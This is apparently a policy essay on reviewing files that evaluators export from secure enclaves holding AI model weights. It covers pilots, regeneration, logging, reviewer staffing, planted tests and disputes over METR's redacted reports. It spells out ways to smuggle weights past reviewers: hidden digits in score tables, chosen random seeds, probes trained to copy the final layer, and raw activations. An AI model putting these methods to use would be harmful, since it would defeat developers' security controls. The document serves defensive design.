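A reviewer may be able to tell what a 50-line program does even when she can't tell what a column of numbers contains. Data services have plenty of experience with submitted code. OpenSAFELY runs researchers' code for them, and LISSY screens code before running it. Both also rely on people being able to inspect the results, at least when something looks wrong. Reviewers of exports beside model weights often can't judge the results by inspecting them, so they have to rely more on the code.

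In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested joint approval of code. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used a hardware enclave and PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined. Each organisation supplied its asset and an invented stand-in of the same form. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the stand-ins. Both organisations read and signed the code, then the enclave ran it on the real assets, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. A shared log let both sides see every action.

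The pilot involved nothing confidential. The model was GPT-2, which is small, old and public, and the test data was five rows from a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) fairly describes the pilot as a demonstration that a government body and a company can agree on shared control of an evaluation and enforce it.

Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes with everybody on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that were spent moving files and running the code. At that rate, an evaluator who changed her code 20 times a day would need more than nine hours of calls daily.

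The first evaluation with real secrets on both sides used PySyft in August 2026, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed. The evaluation is called "double-blind" because the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another evaluation with its own private prompts.

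Code ran only after both sides had approved it, but the design lets either side black out part of a program if the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. In the pilot, nobody could check all the code against the list, because Google's software included proprietary functions that the engineers couldn't replace in the time they had. AVERI went ahead knowing this, and since the unchecked code was Google's, the gap was a greater risk to AVERI's prompts than to Google's weights.

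It is less clear what left the enclave. In the general design, the evaluator receives aggregate metrics, such as the share of answers that were unsafe. In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the outputs, so they apparently received the model's full answers. Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so nobody at Google could have reviewed this export by reading it. The risk to the developer was small because the public could already query the model, but it would be much bigger if the evaluator had access to activations.

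The approved list of functions doesn't prevent weights from leaking, because a program that can't open a network connection could still copy them into its result. The two sides have to agree on the form of the result as well as the code, for example one whole number from 0 to 100 for each test. The enclave can enforce this form without showing the developer the answers.

Programs that are harmless individually can also do harm together. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and write that current hardware has no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest that the chip could run operations only in an approved sequence, or that developers could bundle operations into larger units and check each unit as a whole. Nobody knows yet whether either method would work for research on a model's internals, where people constantly try new combinations. Until someone finds out, the reviewer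 has to read each program alongside the project's earlier ones.

Constant changes are also the main practical difficulty with approving code. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test and sign all code before it runs in a Weight Enclave. That may be necessary against the most capable states, but it would make exploratory research very slow. A less strict rule would let evaluators experiment freely on machines that data cannot leave, and require approval only for the program that produces an export. Evaluators could then try 20 versions in a day and submit one. The approved program should run on a clean machine, in case an earlier experiment altered something.

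Developers can also approve a program once and leave parts of it open to change. If the program runs a list of prompts and counts refusals, a new list doesn't change what the program can export, so the reviewer doesn't need to read the code again.

### Generating the result again

Green and colleagues suggest that researchers submit notebooks without results. The same rule would work well for weights. Staff should also release only the copy that their own run produces, not the researcher's file.

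A researcher could hide a message in the last digits of 300 scores. No reviewer would notice, but rerunning the approved code would remove the message, because the new table would contain the actual scores. Staff should regenerate tables before reviewers read them, because this protection doesn't depend on a reviewer spotting the change.

Anything that the code puts into the result will survive. So will anything in the prompts, since a researcher could paste a secret into a prompt and ask the model to repeat it. A list of prompts that came from outside and hasn't changed since can't contain anything the researcher learned inside. The service can check that the list hasn't changed by recording its digital fingerprint on arrival and comparing it later. Someone still has to read any prompts the researcher wrote inside, perhaps in response to the model's answers.

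Language models usually choose their words partly at random. To reproduce a transcript, staff have to use the same random seed, the number that determines those choices. Even then, small rounding differences between processors can change the text. An exact match is not essential, because staff release their own copy and the researcher only has to confirm that it still supports her finding. She could try 1,000 seeds and submit the one whose transcript happened to carry a signal, but choosing one of 1,000 conveys only about 10 bits.

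Others are developing similar checks for computer clusters. In one design, a device copies the traffic to and from a group of chips, and a second cluster repeats the work to confirm that the outputs are as expected. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, reports that two groups have built prototypes of such devices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme that would force anyone hiding data in a model's outputs to send it slowly or be caught.

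Running everything twice takes a lot of time and compute, especially if a test has an AI agent work on a task for several days. In that case, there can be a single official run. The researcher develops her test in the closed area, staff run the approved version on a clean machine, and the result goes to the exit without her handling it.

### Reviewing what is left and keeping a log

By this stage most score tables have left without anyone reading them. The remaining requests are mostly written findings, transcripts with prompts from inside the environment, and strangers. Data services contribute a sensible first question, whether the checker understands the output at all, and the practice of having two people review it independently. The reviewer of an export beside weights should then ask:

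- Does the text describe a training method or something else the developer keeps secret?
- Does the file contain details that the finding doesn't need, such as response times?
- Would the text help someone misuse the model, and if so, has the developer agreed who may receive it?

A written report should have a page limit. The limit doesn't prevent someone from hiding a short secret in the report, but it keeps the text short enough to read properly. When reviewers refuse a request, they should choose from a short list of standard reasons, because a full explanation could teach a thief what reviewers notice. This will frustrate honest researchers, but publishing the format rules in full would help them avoid some refusals.

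The log should include a copy of every exported file, as ERICA's does, and a record of each decision, as OpenSAFELY's does. The service should also keep a running total of exported bytes, much as the US Census Bureau keeps one of released estimates. It needs separate totals for each person, project and model, because several projects may study the same weights. It should also store the approved code, the random seed and the fingerprint of the prompts, so that somebody can reproduce any export later.

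Researchers must not be able to edit the log, and Thiergart and colleagues recommend a format that reveals tampering. If someone publishes a new way to recover weights from ordinary results, the developer can also use the saved files to check whether past exports contain enough information to do this. But a collection of every export is worth stealing, so it should stay inside the environment.

### Proposals for a governed exit

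Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who worked with Charnock on the study of access levels, has proposed a design that combines several of these steps. He developed it at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, and McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. An evaluator would work through an interface inside an enclave, where she could record activations, alter the model's internal states to see how its behaviour changed, and measure how strongly each part of an input affected the result. Exit controls would restrict and monitor what she took out.

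*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* outlines a very similar system, with an interface that gives evaluators useful signals without showing them the weights, and a "governed egress pipeline" that limits how much anyone could extract. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but the interface as still needing to be built and tested.

Pour Demain has tested part of the idea. It used an enclave to run a tool that records activations from GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave made this work about a third slower, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of the model. Most of the difference is because the tool makes the processors run one small operation at a time, with encrypted communication in between. A better-designed tool could probably avoid some of the slowdown. Even a slowdown of a third is tolerable for an evaluation, so speed doesn't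 seem to be the main obstacle.

McCann-Sayles and Verma add that Pour Demain demonstrated the controls on access. Both writers work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform used in the test, and they do not report any attempt to get anything past the controls. The test used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so the model's weights were not secret. The test shows that the research tools run in an enclave, but it provides little evidence of how well the controls on what leaves the enclave would protect a secret model.

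RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a more radical alternative, in which models run in buildings designed to operate under attack from the most capable states, with "data diodes" that let information pass in only one direction. It says that developers could build them now from proven technology. But the software would be fixed and physical access restricted, so the design suits a model that answers questions for emergency services better than it suits an evaluator who brings new code.

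| Project | What people have done | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 enclave pilot | Joint approval of code, with a public model and five rows of data | Confidential assets |
| Gemini pilot, August 2026 | Joint approval with a proprietary model and private prompts, on a single processor for AI | Inspection of all the code, and larger models spread over many machines |
| Tlaie's governed exit | Recording of activations in an enclave on a large open model, and a demonstration of access controls | A trial with secret weights, and a test of the exit against someone trying to cheat |
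| SL5 outbound limit | A draft standard | An agreed rate |
| RAND's data centre | A published design | Detailed engineering and a prototype |

OpenMined described a European pilot as a proposal in November 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that organisations have not put in place all the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible. The evidence is strongest for approving code jointly and weakest for checking exports as they leave, even though that is where a theft would happen.

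### Sorting five exports

Suppose an evaluator has spent a month with a trillion-parameter model that has a width of 16,384 and is stored at two bytes per number. She asks to export five files. The last column assumes the limit of 6,300 bytes per second.

| Export | Size | Class | Decision | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 3 KB | Runner | Release automatically | Under a second |
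| Transcript | 20 KB | Repeater | Release after regeneration and reading | 3 seconds |
| Linear probe | 33 KB | Repeater | Usually keep inside and release its accuracy | 5 seconds |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8.6 GB | Alien | Refuse, and release a short summary | 16 days |
| Activations for a million tokens | 33 GB | Alien | Refuse, and run the analysis inside | 60 days |

**The score table** gives the model's results on 50 tests, with six numbers for each. Approved code produced it, the scores have three digits, and the columns match the agreed format, so software can release it at once. The scores may give a rough idea of the model's size, but the developer accepted that when it agreed to the evaluation. Automatic release also protects the evaluator, because nobody at the company can delay an embarrassing result.

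**The transcript** is a conversation of about 3,000 words in which the evaluator tries to persuade the model to help with a cyberattack. She wrote some of the prompts inside the secure environment after seeing earlier answers, so a reviewer has to read them. Staff generate the conversation again and read the new copy, which they release if the model refused to help. If the model gave working instructions, only the people named in the disclosure agreement should receive the full text, and the public report can describe what happened.

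One transcript poses no risk to the weights, but 10,000 of them would take up 200 MB and could help someone train an imitation of the model. The reviewer should therefore check the project's total exports and ask whether a few examples would support the finding as well as the full set.

**The linear probe** is a simple detector. It multiplies each of the 16,384 activations at some point in the model by a number of its own and adds up the results:

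result = p₁ × a₁ + p₂ × a₂ + … + p₁₆₃₈₄ × a₁₆₃₈₄.

The *a*'s are activations and the *p*'s are the probe. If the evaluator trained the probe on true and false statements, a high result might mean the model is processing something false. The file is 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes, so a thief would need 61 million files of that size to carry the whole model.

A probe can reveal a model's weights, so it would be a mistake to approve one just because it is a kind of regression. A checker in a data service would probably do so, since Ritchie classes regression coefficients as safe. But a language model's final layer also computes each token's score as a weighted sum of internal numbers. If a researcher trains a probe to predict the model's score for the word "cat" from those numbers, the training will recover the model's own weights for "cat". With 100,000 such probes, one for each token, she would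 have the whole final layer, in files that look exactly like probes trained for legitimate research.

A probe's training labels should describe the text, for instance as true or false, and shouldn't copy the model's scores or internal numbers. The reviewer can check this by reading the training code. Some legitimate probes do predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. A yes-or-no label for this reveals much less than an exact score, but an expert should look at it.

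Even a probe with no hidden data in it reveals the model's width, and outside the environment there are no activations to run it on. The evaluator mainly needs to report the probe's accuracy, which takes a few bytes. The probe can stay inside for anyone who wants to check her work. If another approved environment holds the same model and needs the probe, staff can retrain it from the approved code and send that copy.

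**The sparse autoencoder** is a larger tool for interpreting activations. It rewrites each list of 16,384 activations as a list of 131,072 numbers called features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as legal language or a mention of Paris. The tool needs one grid of numbers to make the features and another to rebuild the activations:

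2 × 16,384 × 131,072 × 2 bytes = about 8.6 GB.

The file is only 0.4% of the size of the two-terabyte model, but it could hold an entire smaller model with 4 billion parameters, or two copies of the final layer. Nobody could find those weights by inspecting the file. Training the tool again to make a clean copy might take a lot of computing, and the file would still exceed any reasonable limit for a project. It is also of little use to someone who doesn't have the model's activations, so the export is easy to refuse. The evaluator can instead export a table of the 200 features that matter to her findings, with a short description of each and how often it appeared. The table would be a few dozen kilobytes, which a reviewer could read.

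Stopping this file requires a limit on the size of each file or project, because under the hardware limit alone the file could leave in 16 days at full speed.

**The activations** record what one layer of the model computed for a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words of text:

1,000,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = about 33 GB.

Researchers want such files because they can try many analyses without going back to the model. A thief could use them to help work out the model's weights. Where a step only multiplies activations by a matrix of weights, someone who has the activations from before and after that step can solve for the weights. With a width of 16,384, about 16,384 suitable tokens would be enough, and this file has 61 times as many. One layer's activations may provide only the before or the after values, but a later request could supply the others.

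The developer should refuse to release the file and instead give the evaluator more computing time inside the secure environment, where she can run her analyses and export the results as tables. The disadvantage for her is that she may have a new idea after her access ends. Letting her return later, or send in new code for staff to run, would be much safer than letting her take the file.

### Fixed rules and judgement

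Principles-based checking allows exceptions when a researcher can show that an output is safe. She couldn't show this for the two largest files in the example. In a data service, she can argue that nobody could identify two diabetic men in a small national sample, and an experienced checker can assess that argument. To justify exporting 33 GB of activations, she would have to show that nothing is hidden in them and that nobody will ever combine them with another file. No reviewer could assess those claims, however honest she was. An exception would then depend on how persuasive or well known she was, and a spy could also have those qualities.

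Ritchie's main objection to fixed rules is that nobody can predict what researchers will produce. That objection is also weaker here, because a limit on bytes works the same way for a table, a picture or a kind of result that nobody has thought of yet.

Refusing an export also usually does less harm. Merging two small cells in a medical table may destroy the finding, but an evaluator who has to leave activations inside the secure environment can normally still get her answer, though only if she has enough time and computing power there. If a developer gives her five days and refuses every large file, the rules will protect the weights but also prevent the evaluation.

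Fixed rules therefore work well for limiting file formats, numerical precision, file sizes and export totals, and for banning raw activations. A reviewer should be able to block an export that meets all of these rules, for example because it describes a secret training method, but not to release one that breaks any of them. The usual exception works the other way, letting a researcher go below a threshold.

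If a limit turns out to be wrong, the developer should change it for everyone, after a delay, and not while deciding a particular request. For example, if three evaluators in a row need 150 MB for legitimate transcripts and the limit is 100 MB, the developer can recalculate how long a theft would take at 150 MB and publish the new limit. This is slower than granting an exception, but nobody can get a higher limit by pressuring a reviewer.

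People still have to decide several things that limits can't settle: whether a program does what its author claims, whether a new kind of result could reveal weights, who may read a description of a dangerous ability, and how much of the model's structure is worth keeping secret. For example, blocking a graph because it shows 16,384 columns protects nothing if the developer has already published the model's width.

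## Who reviews, who may refuse, and how the review is tested

Fixed limits can stop a large file of activations, but somebody still has to read the evaluator's report and decide whether a paragraph reveals a training method. It matters who employs these reviewers and how far their power to refuse extends, because a developer's employee may want to block an embarrassing finding, while a colleague of the evaluator may be too ready to approve it.

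### Three homes for the reviewers

| | Developer | Evaluator's organisation | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model and what is secret about it | Knows the research, but may not recognise a secret | Has to learn both |
| Access to secrets | Already has them | Would have to learn what to block | Would hold secrets from several developers |
| Delay | Short if staff have time | Short | Probably longest, at least at first |
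| Conflict of interest | May want to hide bad results | Wants to publish | Smallest, depending on who pays |

The developer has a clear advantage in expertise because its internal teams know their own systems deeply, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out. But those teams have other work, and Charnock and colleagues warn that outside access can strain a developer's staff. They suggest a dedicated liaison and separation of duties. For export review, separation should mean that nobody who built the model, or whose bonus depends on its launch, decides what an evaluator can take out.

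Placing the reviewers at the evaluator's organisation would resemble the Australian ERICA platform, where a member of the project approves its exports. Approval by a project member is a weak check even for honest mistakes, and the developer would also have to trust the evaluator's security. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May somebody probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

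Evaluators also protect secrets by limiting what their own staff know. In February, METR (2026) described rules that sort information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A colleague who reviewed every export would have to know about all of these projects. Charnock and colleagues worry about a milder version of this problem, in which evaluators who work for several developers unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

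A neutral body would have the smallest conflict of interest, but hardly any candidates exist. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation but wouldn't read exports itself. A body that did read exports from every developer would be an attractive target for spies.

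It is probably best to divide the work between the developer's staff and a neutral body. The staff should run the exit and make the first decision, because they already know the secrets. The neutral body should hear appeals and test the reviewers, which requires seeing only a few files. The evaluator should be able to tell the public when the developer has refused an export.

### Limits on the power to refuse

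Data services have long dealt with outside organisations that want to approve results. Green and colleagues prefer that data owners give only advice, by an agreed deadline. They also want checkers to look only for disclosure risk, even when a government department is sensitive about the findings. If an owner insists on a right to refuse because it knows something secret about the data, they suggest training the service's own checkers in that knowledge.

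The practice of checking outputs only for confidentiality would also suit exports beside model weights. A developer should be able to refuse an export because it breaks a size limit, describes a secret method or contains dangerous instructions that only the agreed recipients should see, but not because the finding is unfair, badly argued or bad for business. The developer can still point out mistakes, and the evaluator is free to ignore the comments. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

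The developer's approval can't be purely advisory for exports beside model weights. The developer knows things that the evaluator's staff don't, and training more people to recognise its secrets would spread those secrets. No developer would let an evaluator overrule it on whether a paragraph reveals how it trains its models. The developer's refusal should therefore hold until somebody neutral has reviewed it.

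In a data service, an owner who misses the review deadline can lose the chance to comment. Beside model weights, automatic release after a missed deadline could cause a leak just because a reviewer was on holiday, and automatic refusal would reward the developer for delaying. The export could instead go to the neutral body when the deadline passes. If the developer has three working days and the appeal takes two, the evaluator waits a week at most. That is tolerable in a month-long evaluation, where she can keep working inside while she waits, but too long for someone who has the model for only five days.

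The record of each refusal should give the reason, the date and the name of the person who decided. The evaluator should add whether her conclusion depends on the missing material, because a single refused measurement may matter more than many refused details.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A study METR published in November 2026 is a hard test of these rules. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

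Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to use the unreleased models. The weights were therefore never at risk. Anthropic wanted to protect secrets that could fit in a sentence or a small table, so protecting them depended on a reader's judgement.

Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe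 without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A UK House of Commons committee then asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the material was highly commercially sensitive. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

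There is a good case for Anthropic's position. A competitor could use a disclosed training method at once, and no later decision could undo the disclosure. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could also speed up the race METR was trying to measure. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had promised evaluators deep access precisely because it couldn't publish everything, and it might offer much less if evaluators could publish what they saw. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report.

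However, the redactions left readers with the conclusions but without most of the best evidence, three weeks after Anthropic's October announcement had said that evaluators would share both. METR acknowledged, as quoted by Brinsa, that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss worse because another expert might have read the same figures differently. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help to show whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

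The published text gives some reassurance that Anthropic redacted only confidential material, because it includes embarrassing passages that a company hiding bad news would probably have removed first. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day under the same terms, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa adds that METR was able to reveal a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2", while in the private one it put its central estimate just below two and thought a higher figure plausible.

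That is evidence about the conclusions but not about each redaction. Anthropic alone decided which non-public information to remove, and outsiders can't tell how much of that information it could have released safely.

Liam Byrne (2026), chair of the Commons committee, replied to Anthropic on the day it refused. He accepted that commercial sensitivity can justify not publishing material, but not that it rules out showing it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. In effect he was appealing against the refusal, though nobody had agreed on an appeal procedure. Byrne is right that confidential disclosure differs from publication, but every additional reader could leak the material, and a parliamentary committee may not be equipped to protect or interpret it. Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

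An appeal reader chosen in advance would have dealt with both objections. That person could have read the redacted evidence on Anthropic's premises and then stated publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions and whether each redaction protected a real secret. METR has done similar work on Anthropic's own reports, but somebody else has to do it when METR is the author. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the drafts with and without redactions, and METR (2026) also covered the redactions in its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6.

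### Other published terms

Few contracts between developers and evaluators are public, but METR has described several. For a May 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let each company approve which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but gave none of them editorial control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under stricter terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements.

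| METR's review | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May 2026 | Approve the non-public evidence disclosed | Not stated |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its comments |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

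Anthropic redacted least in the review where it had the most power to redact. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from an internal risk report, while the November team saw training metrics and results from unreleased models and so had more to leave out. A count of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a developer's openness unless it comes with a description of what the evaluator saw.

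Some redactions do little harm. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had left out, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. Such a list takes almost no effort to write and lets readers judge how much they are missing. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to make transparency the default. That fits a rule that the developer must justify each redaction, rather than the evaluator having to justify each disclosure.

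### Staffing a small desk

Nobody has published working times for export review beside model weights, so any estimate has to start from assumptions. Suppose evaluators submit 100 exports a month. Software releases 60 of them, mostly score tables. Two people each spend 45 minutes on every one of the other 40, including the code behind it, and they pass 10 to an expert who needs three hours for each:

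40 exports × 45 minutes × 2 reviewers = 60 hours

10 exports × 3 hours = 30 hours

The total is 90 hours, a little over half of a full-time month of 160 hours. The table shows how much this depends on the assumptions.

| Change | Hours a month | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.6 |
| 20 exports a month instead of 100 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Experts see 20 exports instead of 10 | 120 | 0.8 |
| Each review takes 90 minutes | 150 | 0.9 |
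| Both of the last two | 180 | 1.1 |

The desk needs five people, which is more than these figures suggest. Two reviewers have to read each export, a third has to provide cover, and there should be two experts. Each person works on exports for a small part of the week. A developer can find them among its existing staff if their managers set aside time for it. A neutral body could share five people among several developers, which would be cheaper.

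Reviewing exports beside model weights is likely to take longer than OpenSAFELY's reviews, which probably averaged under 10 minutes. OpenSAFELY's reviewers check health tables against familiar rules. Here a reviewer has to read transcripts, and at 250 words a minute a 10,000-word report takes 40 minutes just to read. The reviewer also has to understand a program and compare it with the project's earlier ones.

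Automating the easy requests also raises the average time per manual review. Imagine a data service where 80% of requests take 5 minutes and 20% take 15, for an average of 7. If software takes over the 5-minute requests, the average for manual reviews rises to 15. Managers who compared the two averages might think their staff had become half as productive. A new desk should time its first 50 manual reviews, keep the slowest in the figures, and then redo the estimate.

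### Planting exports that reviewers should stop

Reviewers may never see a real attempt at theft, so somebody has to plant test exports in their ordinary queue. Some should contain material the reviewers ought to stop, such as a paragraph about a made-up training method that the developer has put on its secret list, or a probe whose training code copies the model's own scores.

Test files have to be realistic but safe. They should arrive through an evaluator's normal account, with her agreement, and any weights hidden in them should come from a public model. Someone outside the review desk has to intercept any test file the reviewers approve, so that a failed test doesn't send anything out. The neutral body is best placed to write the files, because a developer's own staff tend to think of the tricks their colleagues already look for.

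Suppose the desk catches all 60 planted exports of one kind. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is

(1 − m)^60.

At a miss rate of 5%, that chance is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives m = 4.9%. So the desk can say with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 5% of exports of this kind, because a higher miss rate would nearly always have produced at least one miss. A perfect score on a smaller test means much less:

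| Planted exports of one kind, all caught | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the reviewers miss one of the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%. Planting five exports a month would add seven and a half hours to the reviewers' work, and a desk would need a year to reach 60. If it divides those 60 evenly among six kinds, it has only 10 of each, and reviewers who catch all 10 of one kind could still miss a quarter of that kind in the long run.

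The calculation also assumes that the 60 attempts are independent. If they all use the same trick and the same line of code stops them, they amount to one successful test. Even files of the same kind should therefore differ in author, length and method of concealment.

A perfect score doesn't show whether reviewers would catch kinds of material that nobody planted. Reviewers who recognise all 60 descriptions of secret methods may still miss every file with weights hidden in the last digits of its numbers, and adding another 600 descriptions wouldn't change that. The people who write the tests should therefore add new kinds regularly, and the desk should report a separate result for each kind instead of an overall score.

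Planting forbidden files also changes the miss rate it is meant to measure. Five planted files among 45 manual reviews make forbidden material much more common than usual, and people are better at finding things they see often. Reviewers therefore miss less while the tests continue, but the miss rate would rise soon after the tests stopped.

### Harmless exports, rotation and audit

The desk needs test exports that are harmless and should pass, as well as planted thefts, because reviewers who refused everything would catch every theft. If the desk blocks three of 60 harmless exports, its false-refusal rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%.

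Testers could also use harmless exports to detect a conflict of interest. They could write 30 pairs of reports that contain no secrets and differ only in whether the finding flatters the developer, then send the two reports in each pair to different reviewers. Suppose the desk refuses six of the critical reports and none of the flattering ones. If the finding had no effect on refusals, all six refused reports would be critical only about 2% of the time. That result would justify an investigation, and no one could get the same evidence by reading the reviewers' written reasons.

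A reviewer who handles one project for months may come to trust the researcher or give in to her, and a spy could more easily influence one predictable person. Rotating reviewers reduces these risks, but somebody has to remember the project's earlier programs. One of the two reviewers could stay with a project while the other changes every month or so, without the researcher knowing who comes next.

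The last test is to reread files that have already been released. At 90 releases a month, the desk releases 1,080 files a year. If an auditor reads a random tenth of them and finds nothing wrong, nearly 30 bad files could still be among the year's releases, even if she never makes a mistake. A random sample is useful for estimating ordinary errors, but the auditor should also read every export close to a size limit and every export from a project whose total is growing unusually fast. She should read a sample of the refused files too, since an evaluator who has moved on to another project may not bother to appeal.

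### Records for an outside judge

Someone who has to decide whether an export review is adequate shouldn't rely on the developer's description of it. These records would let her check:

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The contract with the evaluator | Who can refuse, on what grounds and by when; who pays; whether the evaluator can disclose a refusal |
| The release rules, with dated changes | Limits that changed while a particular request was waiting |
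| The log of decisions | Refusals without a listed ground; days spent with each party |
| The list of redactions | Which conclusions depend on missing evidence |
| Appeals | How many there were and how often the developer lost |
| Running totals of exported bytes | Totals for each person, project and model, with no gaps |
| Results of planted tests | The kinds planted, the number of each, who wrote them and who knew |
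| Audits of released and refused files | How the auditor chose the sample, and what changed afterwards |
| Reviewers' interests | Shares, bonuses and earlier work on the model |

A developer can't reasonably object that all of this is secret, because most of it is dates, counts and grounds. The judge should also read some of the refused passages herself, under whatever security the developer requires. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows why she should arrange this access at the start. It assessed a February 2026 risk report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, but didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.
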